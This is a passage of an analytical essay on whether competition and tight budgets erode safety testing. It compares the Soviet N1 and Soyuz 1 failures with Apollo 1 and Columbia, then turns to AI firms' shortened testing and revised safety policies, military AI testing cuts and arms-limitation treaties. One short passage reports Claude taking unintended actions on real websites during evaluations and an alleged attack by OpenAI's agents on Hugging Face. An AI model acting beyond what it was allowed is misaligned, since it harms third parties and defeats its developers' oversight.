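It is also unclear which AI systems would be the riskier substitutes. Officials in the 1950s knew that a hydrogen bomb could do far more damage than an infantry division. A developer with less compute might settle for a smaller model that can do less harm, in which case the limit improves safety. Or it might promise customers the same results and try to deliver them by giving a less reliable model more freedom to act. Regulators who want to limit compute would need to know which option a developer is likely to choose.

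## Tests skipped in the race to the Moon

British engineers at Windscale were short of both money and time, so it is hard to tell which shortage did more harm. The race to the Moon is a better comparison because the United States and the Soviet Union had the same goal in the same years but very different budgets. Both skipped important tests. The American space shuttle is a later case, with a shrinking budget and no rival.

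NASA had spent about $25 billion on the Apollo programme by 1973. According to figures published after the Cold War, the Soviet Union had spent about 3.6 billion roubles ($4 billion at the official 1960s exchange rate) on the N1 Moon rocket and its spacecraft by the start of that year. The conversion is rough because the Soviet state set its own prices and wages.

The Soviet programme also started late. In June 1963 its leading designer, Sergei Korolev, excited Nikita Khrushchev with his plans for a landing, but Khrushchev became less keen when Korolev put the cost at the equivalent of $40 billion, according to Invention & Technology's *How The Soviets Didn’t Beat Us To The Moon*. The government did not approve a landing until August 1964, more than three years after President Kennedy promised an American one by the end of the decade.

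The Soviet Union then spread its money thinly. *Challenge to Apollo* (2000), Asif Siddiqi's history for NASA, describes how Korolev's design bureau worked on three crewed programmes at once: the Soyuz spacecraft for Earth orbit, a flight around the Moon and a landing. The bureau was 51 million roubles short in 1965 and even shorter in 1966, and officials cut corners on ground and flight equipment.

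### A rocket stage never fired on the ground

The N1's first stage had thirty engines. Leonid Voskresenskiy, one of Korolev's deputies, wanted to build a rig that would hold the whole stage down while all the engines fired. He estimated it would cost a hundred million roubles and take at least three to four years. Korolev refused, and another deputy, Vasily Mishin, supported him. Boris Chertok (2011), in *Rockets and People*, recalls raising the matter with Korolev around the end of 1964. Chertok, also a deputy, thought firing the complete stage was the best way to confirm that it was reliable. Korolev answered that he understood the benefits, but that they could not even ask for the rig if they wanted to build the rocket.

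Korolev had reasons for this. The rig could not have begun operating before 1968, and the government wanted a landing by that year. Money was short, the builders at the launch site were already behind, and Korolev feared that officials would cut the N1's funding. "We are poorer," he told Chertok, comparing the Soviet Union with the United States.

But skipping the test did not keep the programme on schedule. The N1 did not fly until 21 February 1969, and the rig might have been ready by then. A month earlier, a failed launch of the spacecraft meant to fly around the Moon had cost 100 million roubles, as much as Voskresenskiy had estimated the rig would cost.

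Individual first-stage engines had run for more than 100,000 seconds in ground tests, but the thirty had never run together. Reliability specialists expected at least one engine failure in every two launches, so Chertok's team had built an automatic system to shut down a failing engine before it exploded. On the first flight, this system shut down two healthy engines before liftoff. Vibration then broke small pipes, a fire started, and after 69 seconds the system shut down the remaining engines. In the NASA history, Siddiqi concludes that the main problem was the lack of ground testing for the complete first stage.

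The second N1 fell back onto its launch pad in July 1969 and destroyed it, less than three weeks before Americans landed on the Moon. The third went out of control in June 1971. The fourth exploded in November 1972, seconds before its first stage was due to finish firing. The government stopped the programme in 1974.

The rig would probably have revealed the faults behind the first failure, but perhaps not all of the others. The third rocket began to roll because of unexpected forces from the exhaust of its many engines, and engineers might have missed those forces with the stage fixed to a stand. Siddiqi (2014), in *Fighting Each Other*, lists poor management, technological limits and economic shortages among the N1's problems, but notes that journalists, historians and participants kept returning to the feud between Korolev and Valentin Glushko, the leading designer of Soviet rocket engines.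 Korolev had turned instead to Nikolai Kuznetsov's bureau, which had no experience with engines of this kind, a weakness that a ground test could have exposed but not fixed.

NASA, by contrast, fired a complete first stage of its Moon rocket, the Saturn V, on the ground in April 1965, two and a half years before the rocket's first flight. It then test-fired each first stage before launching it. All thirteen Saturn Vs reached orbit, but ground testing did not catch every problem. On the second flight, in April 1968, the rocket shook violently and two second-stage engines shut down early.

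NASA also skipped a step in 1963, when George Mueller, who ran its crewed programmes, dropped a plan to test the Saturn V's stages in flight one at a time. The first Saturn V flew with all three stages working, which saved time and money. The N1's designers also flew their stages together from the start, but NASA had already fired its stages on the ground, using test stands paid for by its larger budget, which made the shortcut less dangerous. The Saturn V's first stage was also easier to test because it had five large engines instead of the N1's thirty smaller ones, so money does not account for the whole difference between the two rockets.

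### Soyuz 1

The cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died on 24 April 1967, when the parachutes of Soyuz 1 failed and the craft hit the ground at 144 kilometres per hour. All three attempts to fly the new Soyuz spacecraft without a crew had gone badly. In November 1966 the first craft lost most of its steering fuel within minutes of reaching orbit, and its self-destruct system blew it up during its return. In December the second craft's escape rocket fired on the launch pad and set off an explosion that killed one man. The third craft returned in February 1967 with a hole in its base that would have killed a crew.

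Mishin, who had taken over the design bureau after Korolev died in January 1966, chose to launch two crewed Soyuz craft instead of sending up another without a crew. The two craft would dock in orbit so that two cosmonauts could cross from one to the other. Most of the designers and engineers he consulted supported a crewed flight, but Ivan Prudnikov, a department head, objected that the strengthened heat shield had not been tested enough. The state commission in charge of Soyuz approved the plan.

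Another test would mainly have taken time. After the December explosion, the bureau added a flight to the schedule and launched it within eight weeks. By April it had two rockets and two spacecraft ready. It could have flown them without crews, as it did with another pair that October, but it would then have needed two more of each for the cosmonauts.

The Soviet Union had not launched anyone for two years, while the Americans had flown ten crewed Gemini missions. Siddiqi thinks the Soyuz flight was probably timed to fall near the public holiday on 1 May. Mishin later complained of officials who shouted "Let's go, let's go!" at overworked engineers. But he denied that pressure had led to mistakes, and said no one responsible for a Soyuz system would have approved the flight without being certain the system worked.

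Nikolai Kamanin, the general in charge of the cosmonauts, was less confident. On 15 April he wrote in his diary that he doubted the mission would fully succeed, although he saw no strong enough reason to object. In March he had told Warsaw Radio that the Soviet programme was free of the unnecessary haste that had killed three American astronauts.

One of Komarov's solar panels did not open when he reached orbit, and two of the systems for pointing the spacecraft failed. The commission cancelled the second launch and had him return using a difficult manual procedure, which he carried out well. But the main parachute stuck in its container, and the reserve could not fill with air because the small parachute meant to pull out the main one was still attached.

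The official inquiry blamed friction and a difference in air pressure, an effect that four drop tests had not revealed. According to an unofficial account, which Siddiqi finds more likely, technicians left the covers off the parachute containers while baking a protective coating onto the spacecraft, and some of the coating roughened the containers' inner walls. They treated the second craft the same way, so its crew would probably have died too if the solar panel had opened and the mission had gone ahead.

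The known faults were therefore a reason not to fly, but they did not cause Komarov's death. An uncrewed flight would have revealed the parachute fault only if technicians had prepared that craft the same way. Flying the two April craft empty would have revealed it without killing anyone. The Soviet Union did not launch another crew for 18 months.

### The Apollo fire

On 27 January 1967, Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing the countdown for the first crewed Apollo flight when a fire broke out in their spacecraft. The cabin contained pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure and many flammable materials. The pressure of the hot gas held the inner hatch shut, and the men soon lost consciousness and died.

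The rocket under the spacecraft had no fuel, and the organisations in charge had not classed the test as dangerous. According to the Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations*, they had no procedure for a fire inside the cabin, and no fire, rescue or medical teams were standing by. Nobody had tested a complete, flight-ready spacecraft for vibration. The manufacturer, North American Aviation, had delivered the craft with 113 significant engineering changes still to make and issued 623 more engineering orders afterwards. Testers received 209 pages of revisions to their instructions the evening before the fire. The board concluded that these revisions arrived too late for people to learn them but did not contribute to the accident.

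The missing precautions were cheap for a programme of this size. Within the ten weeks before the board reported, the investigators burned a full-scale copy of the cabin and closely reproduced the fire. NASA could have done this earlier. In April 1966 an Apollo air-supply unit had caught fire during a NASA-funded test in pure oxygen. The engineers who investigated had called for a more careful choice of materials, but NASA did not act on their warning in time.

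The Apollo 204 Review Board blamed problems in management and in relations between NASA's centres and the contractor. It did not list Kennedy's deadline among its findings, although one would expect a stream of late changes in a hurried programme. The findings were severe even though NASA had appointed the board, and the board worried that readwould take them as an indictment of the entire crewed programme.

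NASA did not launch another crew for more than 20 months. Engineers fitted a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, replaced much of the flammable material and added nitrogen to the cabin air on the launch pad. In April 1967 NZPA-Reuter's *Apollo Disaster* reported that the defects might have lost the United States the race to the Moon. But NASA kept testing the Saturn V without crews during the halt, and landed on the Moon in July 1969.

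The United States could stop partly because it had money, and partly because the Soyuz 1 accident grounded Soviet crews two weeks after that report. Before then, the American halt could have given Soviet engineers time for another test. Siddiqi suggests in the NASA history that the halt eased some of the pressure on them but also gave them hope of catching up. A rival's accident can thus make a race look closer, and in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a closer race is a reason to take more risks.

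### Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. During the launch 16 days earlier, a piece of foam had come off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. Engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. Mission managers did not pursue the request, because they believed foam could not do serious damage and that nobody could repair the wing anyway.

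The photographs would have cost almost nothing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had recognised the damage early enough. NASA had also never tested what a piece of foam that large would do to a wing's front edge. In July 2003 the investigators fired one at a wing panel, and it made a hole about 40 centimetres across.

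NASA was not racing a rival, but it was short of money. The shuttle programme's budget had lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power in a decade. John Logsdon, a member of the board, told PBS that the programme had been squeezed during the 1990s to fund NASA's other work. Some analysts also blamed Congress and the White House for starving the shuttle of funds, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A harsh critique of NASA's culture*.

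NASA had also promised to deliver a major part of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers received a screen saver that counted down to the date. When foam came off another shuttle's tank in October 2002, they kept flying while they investigated. The board named politics, budgets, schedule pressure and complacency among the causes, according to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* (2003). Graham Warwick of FlightGlobal reported that the board found safety had lost out to cost and schedule, with echoes of the 1986 Challenger accident.

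Budget cuts help explain why NASA had fewer people to question its managers, but not why the managers turned down nearly free photographs.

### Separating money from haste

| | Budget | Deadline | Step left out | What it would have taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | Small | Moon landing by 1968 | Firing the whole first stage on the ground | 100 million roubles and at least three to four years | Four failed launches |
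| Soyuz 1 | Small | No official date, but pressure to fly by May 1967 | Another flight without a crew | About two months and more spacecraft | One death, no crewed flights for 18 months |
| Apollo 1 | Large | Moon landing by the end of 1969 | Fire test of a full-scale cabin | Less than ten weeks | Three deaths, no crewed flights for 20 months |
| Columbia | Shrinking | Space station delivery by February 2004 | Photographs of the wing | A request to the military | Seven deaths, no shuttle flights for 30 months |

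Only the N1's missing test was expensive relative to its programme's budget. A richer Soviet programme might well have built the test rig, as NASA built stands for the Saturn V. In the other three cases, the people in charge could have paid for the missing step but did not think it worth the delay or did not see the danger. Money does not make managers order the right tests or act on the results, so more of it would have helped only indirectly, for example by paying for more inspectors or letting tired engineers work on fewer projects.

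Like Windscale, these four cases are well known because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often a small budget or a deadline leads to disaster. Accident investigators will also nearly always find a step that somebody skipped. Mueller's decision to fly all the Saturn V's stages together would probably be a famous example of recklessness if the rocket had exploded. The two Soviet cases come from the same design bureau, so they are not independent. Every programme here had a deadline or something close to one, so there is no example of a rich or poor programme that could take its time.

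Apollo 1 alone disproves the rule that a well-funded racer will always be safe, and Columbia and the V-22 Osprey show that a deadline can be dangerous even without a rival. This matters for agreements to limit spending, because if two states capped their budgets but kept their target dates, their engineers would find it harder to pay for large tests like the one Korolev refused, and would have no more time for cheap ones.

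## Testing time and safety commitments in AI companies and armed forces

Investigators of the Apollo fire and the loss of Columbia could read internal documents and question the engineers. Nobody has comparable access to AI companies. Outsiders rely on anonymous testers, published policies and, since October 2026, the filing for Anthropic's share sale. This evidence shows that several safety commitments have weakened since 2023. It is harder to tell whether competition was the cause, since a company may spend less time on testing because it is in a hurry or because its tests have improved.

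### From six months to a few days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to evaluate the risks of its models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, but only days for o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One tester quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* called the change reckless and thought OpenAI should be growing more cautious.

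The newspaper's sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. Testers would know how little time they had, but they might not know why managers had chosen a release date. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, supported part of the account under its own name, writing that it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time and that more effort would probably have brought out stronger capabilities.

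Comparing these two models may exaggerate the change. OpenAI used GPT-4's six months to improve the model's behaviour as well as to test it, and by 2025 it could reuse tests from earlier models. But old tests are of little use for finding dangers nobody has thought of, and a person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

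### Safeguards that depend on a rival's

In the same month, OpenAI revised its rules for models that could cause severe harm. The new version of its *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

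Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause and to OpenAI's decision to make mandatory tests for disinformation risks voluntary. The clause openly ties safety to competition, but OpenAI is not required to use it. OpenAI would have to announce that it was using the clause, so outsiders should be able to tell when it does.

The last condition stops companies that adopt the clause from lowering each other's safeguards indefinitely, but the least careful company still determines how low they can go. Suppose three companies adopt the same clause and a fourth releases a powerful model with almost no protection. Each of the three may then weaken its safeguards, but only to a level above the fourth company's.

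How much danger a second unprotected model adds depends on the kind of disaster. Somebody who wants help with a biological weapon can already use the first, so another may add little risk. Loss of control is different, because every poorly supervised system adds another chance of an accident. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule out weaker safeguards in that case. But the company judges this itself. According to The Decoder, an internal group advises and management makes the final decision.

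### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the company's public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risks below acceptable levels. Anthropic would have to pause if a model's abilities exceeded what those measures could handle. On 24 February 2026, the company announced a rewritten policy that no longer included the promise to pause (Anthropic, 2026).

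Anthropic gave competition as a reason. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July. In it, the company argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Tan's model also assumes that a rival will cause the danger anyway. Anthropic adds that the situation it describes has not yet arisen. It therefore gave up the promise before any rival had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind.

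The old promise had also been weaker than it sounded. In a footnote to the October 2024 version, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent measures. Anthropic had also loosened other requirements in earlier revisions, citing reasons unrelated to rivals. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced teams to test often instead of thoroughly. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its next level of security to withstand sophisticated insiders, arguing that the threats did not warrant it. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model held to that level. The timing was convenient, but it does not prove that Anthropic was under pressure from a competitor.

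Anthropic's obligations under its current policy depend on its rivals. The strictest rules apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
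| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safety measures | Match or exceed their protection, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These rules resemble the behaviour of racers in the formal models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader can take more precautions when its lead is longer, and in the RAND game, states take care if they expect their rival to do the same. The table has no commitment to delay when Anthropic is level with a careless rival, the situation many of the models predict is most dangerous. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

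So far Anthropic has weakened a promise about the future more than its existing safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, whose authors at first reacted rather negatively to the policy, finds that the company did not lower any safeguard already in place. Anthropic now also publishes regular reports on the overall risk of its models. If the company justifies going ahead largely by citing risks that other developers already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must both approve the report.

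### What companies spend on safety

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, over four years. It set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to do the work. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported that month, citing half a dozen people, that the team had never received close to 20 percent and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

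When he left, Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Windows Central later connected his complaint with the shorter testing times. Competition for customers is one likely reason safety lost priority. But the team also lost influence after Sutskever helped remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and Altman returned within days. Internal conflict, as well as outside competition, can lead a company to deprive a safety team of resources.

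Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, it would have mattered less each year, because it covered only a fifth of the compute the company had secured by 2023. If OpenAI's stock of chips doubled every six months, as Gan assumes for AI companies, that fifth would make up less than 0.1 percent of the total by July 2027.

Anthropic published the newest financial figures in its share-sale filing on 26 October 2026. It spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude, about five times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic did not explain how it divides its computing power between training, research and customers, and Tom's Hardware gives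 no separate figure for safety.

The most important missing number for models of limited budgets is the share of compute that a company spends on safety research. Gan assumes 5 percent. At that share, Anthropic would have spent about $450 million on safety compute in six months, but the real sum could be several times larger or smaller. Because its total computing bill has almost quadrupled, the company could also raise its safety spending every year while the share fell.

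Figures on staff are just as incomplete. In recent months Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and it is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). These transfers are evidence against the claim that competition always pulls people away from safety. However, outsiders cannot calculate how far the balance of staff has shifted without knowing the size of each team before and after the transfers.

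The filing also describes a company under competitive pressure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over much of the work of improving AI. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a special share gives the founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. This protects them somewhat from impatient shareholders, but it does not stop a competitor from releasing a better model.

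### A delay for safety

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. It would use the time to better protect its models against theft and improve their alignment. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, no particular incident prompted the delay, which would last at least six weeks, and longer if safety progress was insufficient. Amodei called the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

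A few weeks before the pause, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a six-week pause delays as much progress as a twelve-week pause would have in 2025. A company that still tests each model for the same number of weeks therefore has less testing time for each step in capability.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical, because no outsider saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. However, Anthropic had already told investors in its October filing that it had delayed training for more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that there was some change to the schedule, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic also warned in the filing that safety measures could slow its capability gains relative to competitors. Meanwhile, it kept releasing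 products, including a new model ten days before the share sale.

Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. The company had held back another model, Mythos, from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that it probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result.

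Anthropic delayed its work unilaterally in the same year that it gave up its promise to do so. A written commitment, strict or loose, can be a poor guide to what a company will do. One voluntary delay is also weak evidence that the company will delay again, because it may by then have a smaller lead or less money. In September, Amodei himself warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom.

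Companies have also stopped particular activities after incidents. In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made a July attack by OpenAI's AI agents on the platform Hugging Face foreseeable.

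### Faster tests and demanding customers

Shorter testing does less harm if machines can do the work faster than people. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was building automated evaluations to keep pace with more frequent releases, alongside deeper expert reviews. Anthropic wanted an internal method of finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached this goal with an automated system in October 2026, almost three months early.

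Anthropic compared the automated system with outsiders' searches for weaknesses, which ran for nearly five months. If a machine can find as many weaknesses in a few days, a company can release its model sooner without making it less safe. But Anthropic assessed its own results, and the comparison covered only the filters that block help with biological weapons. Finding a way past a known filter is easier to automate than finding an ability that nobody expected the model to have.

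Competition can also reward safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a "race to the top" in which companies copy each other's good practices to attract staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Amodei runs Anthropic and so has a stake in this account, but the mechanism is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce.

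Business customers have reason to want reliable AI. More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. A bank that relies on a model will notice if the model invents figures, and can move to a competitor, but the bank has little reason to check whether the same model could help a stranger make a weapon. Customers therefore push companies towards safety work that also improves the product, and much less towards protection against rare disasters that would mostly harm others.

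A customer may want fewer safeguards than the developer does. In February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to label Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain after it refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within about a day, though it said it had kept similar limits.

### Testing in the armed forces

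Hegseth stated his view that slowness is riskier than imperfect alignment in the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, where he also ordered the department to make the newest AI models available within 30 days of public release. He listed testing and certification among the areas where the department should remove obstacles, and created a board that can waive requirements not imposed by law.

Hegseth said these changes were needed to win a race, so rivalry is at least the stated cause. The strategy does not show which tests the armed forces have dropped. The danger also depends on how they use a model. An assistant that summarises documents badly wastes an officer's time, while an error in a system that selects targets could kill people. A 30-day rule is reasonable for the assistant if commanders test weapons for longer.

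In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Defense Department's office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink from 94 people to 46. Congress created the office in 1983 to oversee tests of weapons under realistic conditions and report on them independently. The armed services still run the tests, but a smaller office is less likely to notice if they leave some out, as the developers of the V-22 Osprey did. Hegseth said the office had redundant functions, and he expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year. Unlike the AI strategy, the cut seems to have had more to do with money and bureaucracy than with a foreign rival.

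China's leaders also want speed. In his report to the Communist Party congress in October 2022, Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. Chinese diplomats have sounded more cautious, urging states in a December 2021 position paper to be prudent with military AI and not to use it to seek absolute military advantage. Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither China nor the United States signed a declaration on responsible military AI that 35 countries supported at a summit in Spain in February 2026.

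None of these statements shows how carefully the Chinese military tests its systems. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles and found that defence experts worried AI was not yet trustworthy enough for combat. That fits Scharre's point that commanders want equipment that works. Such worries could slow the Chinese military down, but its leaders might overrule the experts if they believed the United States was about to gain an advantage.

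### Whether deregulation buys security

Governments can reduce safety work by removing rules as well as by cutting test offices. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri uses "Regulation Sacrifice" to mean the belief that a country should abandon safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri accepts the goal of national security but rejects three assumptions needed for deregulation to achieve it: that the resulting lead would last, that the rules slow developers down substantially, and that the extra speed would protect the country more than the rules would.

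Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. A government that weakens its rules for such a lead gives up lasting protection for a temporary advantage. Abiri's figures come from one comparison of chatbots and end in early 2025, and Heffernan more recently estimated that the United States was still about six and a half months ahead. A safety rule that delays American companies by a few weeks would do little harm to the country's position unless AI soon begins to improve itself rapidly.

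Abiri also argues that clear rules can speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty, and credits environmental standards with helping to create the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD. The article's best support is a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. But carmakers usually have years to prepare for a new standard. When AI companies are only a few months apart, a mandatory one-month test could change who releases a model first, even if it did not affect the industry's progress over a decade.

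The argument that deregulation weakens security is stronger for some dangers than for others. Abiri expects deregulation to make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, then to spread the ability to make biological weapons, and eventually to lead companies to deploy AI they cannot control. Rules that stop American models from helping criminals can protect Americans even if China does nothing, as long as the criminals cannot get an equally capable model elsewhere. Many Chinese models have freely available weights, which weakens that protection. The benefit of one country's rules against loss of control depends on what its rival does.

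Abiri therefore makes a good case that deregulation does not automatically bring security, but does not establish that every safety rule is justified. Appeals to the race have been powerful in Washington but have not always succeeded. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, whose supporters warned that the United States might otherwise lose to China, but the ban did not become law.

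### Records that could identify the cause

Testing times would be more informative if companies published what their testers found each week. If testers found ten serious problems in the first week, three in the second and none in the next two, the company would probably miss little by releasing the model after four weeks instead of six months. If testers were still finding three a week at release, testing ended too early, however advanced their tools were.

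Researchers could check whether competition has shortened testing by comparing the same company's tests at different times. If it has, the company should shorten its tests after a competitor announces a strong model and lengthen them when a competitor falls behind. Better tools should shorten tests in both cases. Researchers would need the planned dates as well as the actual ones, since a company might otherwise describe a technical delay as caution.

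Comparing safety spending would require a common definition. For example, research that makes a model follow instructions may reduce the risk of an accident and also make the model easier to sell. Tech Trenches raises a similar problem with Anthropic's new trial rule, under which the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research.

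Independent evaluators working inside the companies could collect much of this information. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit them, and the White House accord encourages others to do the same. But the companies have not given them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. For the armed forces, Congress could ask the Pentagon how many testing requirements its new board has waived, for which systems, and how often those systems later failed.

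## Treaties that limited arms and arms spending

Rivals that will not slow down alone may slow down under an agreement that binds them all. Governments have tried to limit arms races this way since 1899. The great powers have never agreed to cap their military budgets, but they limited battleships in 1922, and the United States and the Soviet Union limited missiles in 1972. These arms races were mostly to build more of a known weapon, and the negotiators cared more about saving money and avoiding war than about preventing accidents.

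### Russia's proposed freeze in 1899

In August 1898 the Russian foreign minister, Count Mikhail Muraviev, invited other governments to a conference on armaments. He wrote that armed peace was becoming a "crushing burden", according to the Ashburton Guardian's *International Disarmament*. His programme, reproduced in Econlib's *Part III, Note A, The Czar and Disarmament*, proposed a fixed period in which no state would increase its forces or military budget. Hawkins (1986) points out in *Captain Mahan, Admiral Fisher and Arms Control at the Hague, 1899* that Russia wanted to stop the growth of armaments without reducing them or upsetting the balance of power.

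Russia had a financial motive to seek a freeze. It lagged behind the West in industry and could not keep up in the arms race, according to EBSCO, and its finance minister thought a ten-year moratorium could bring the leading military states down to Russia's level. Other governments had less reason to want a freeze. At the 1899 Hague conference, the German military delegate, Colonel Gross von Schwarzhoff, denied that taxes were crushing the German people. He also objected that a limit on troop numbers would ignore railways, fortresses and training, which also affect an army's strength.

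The United States was at war with Spain when it was invited to the 1899 Hague peace conference. *Mr. Day to Mr. Hitchcock*, the reply from Secretary of State William Day, said that even America's wartime forces were smaller than the main European powers would accept in peacetime. A freeze on every country's forces would have preserved that difference. According to Scientific Russia's *29 июля 1899 года в Гааге завершилась I Конференция о мирном разрешении*, the delegates of 26 countries did not agree to reduce armaments, but they banned asphyxiating gases, dum-dum bullets and the dropping of explosives from balloons. None of these weapons took up much of a military budget.

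### Counting money at Geneva

The League of Nations opened a disarmament conference in Geneva in 1932. Its experts spent thirteen months studying the accounts of 29 states responsible for 90 percent of the world's military spending. They found that most of the money passed through the military ministries. But according to the League's *Report of the Technical Committee* (1933), civil ministries sometimes paid for recruiting, housing soldiers and buying horses. Colonies, local authorities, special funds and private donors paid for other things.

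The experts designed a standard form for reporting all this spending, but some states could not fill it in from audited accounts until fourteen months after the financial year ended. If a state broke its limit in the first month of a year, the others might have to wait about two years for proof. The experts suggested collecting budget estimates in the meantime, although a state could spend more than it estimated.

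Even accurate spending figures would not have shown how strong each state was, because pay and living standards differed and the same sum bought more soldiers in one country than in another. The experts concluded that spending could be used to follow changes in one country's armaments, but not to compare two countries. Prices were also moving in different directions. In 1932 wholesale prices rose by 3.4 percent in Japan and fell by 18.6 percent in the Netherlands. Under a fixed cap in its own currency, the Netherlands could have bought about 23 percent more after such a change, and Japan about 3 percent less. The experts wanted a permanent commission to adjust the limits.

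The League of Nations' *Report of the National Defence Expenditure Commission to the General Commission* (1933) records that eighteen delegations, including those of France and Poland, supported an immediate limit on total spending. Germany, Italy and four other states wanted four or five years of published accounts first, pointing out that some governments were up to nineteen years behind with theirs. Britain was undecided, and the American expert considered a limit impracticable for the time being.

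The technical problems were real, but they were also convenient for a government that wanted to rearm. Germany left the conference in October 1933. From 1934 it paid for much of its rearmament with bills issued by a shell company called Mefo, which kept the debt out of the published budget. By then, a League of Nations document list shows, the conference's experts were drafting a convention that would have required states only to publish their spending. The conference ended without a treaty.

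### The Soviet proposals at the United Nations

The Soviet Union made more than 20 proposals to cut military budgets in the two decades after 1948, according to Becker's *Soviet Proposals for International Reduction of Military Budgets* (1977). In 1973 its foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council cut their budgets by 10 percent and give a tenth of the savings to developing countries. The General Assembly adopted a resolution along these lines, but the other four permanent members opposed the plan, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Reduction of military budgets* (1988).

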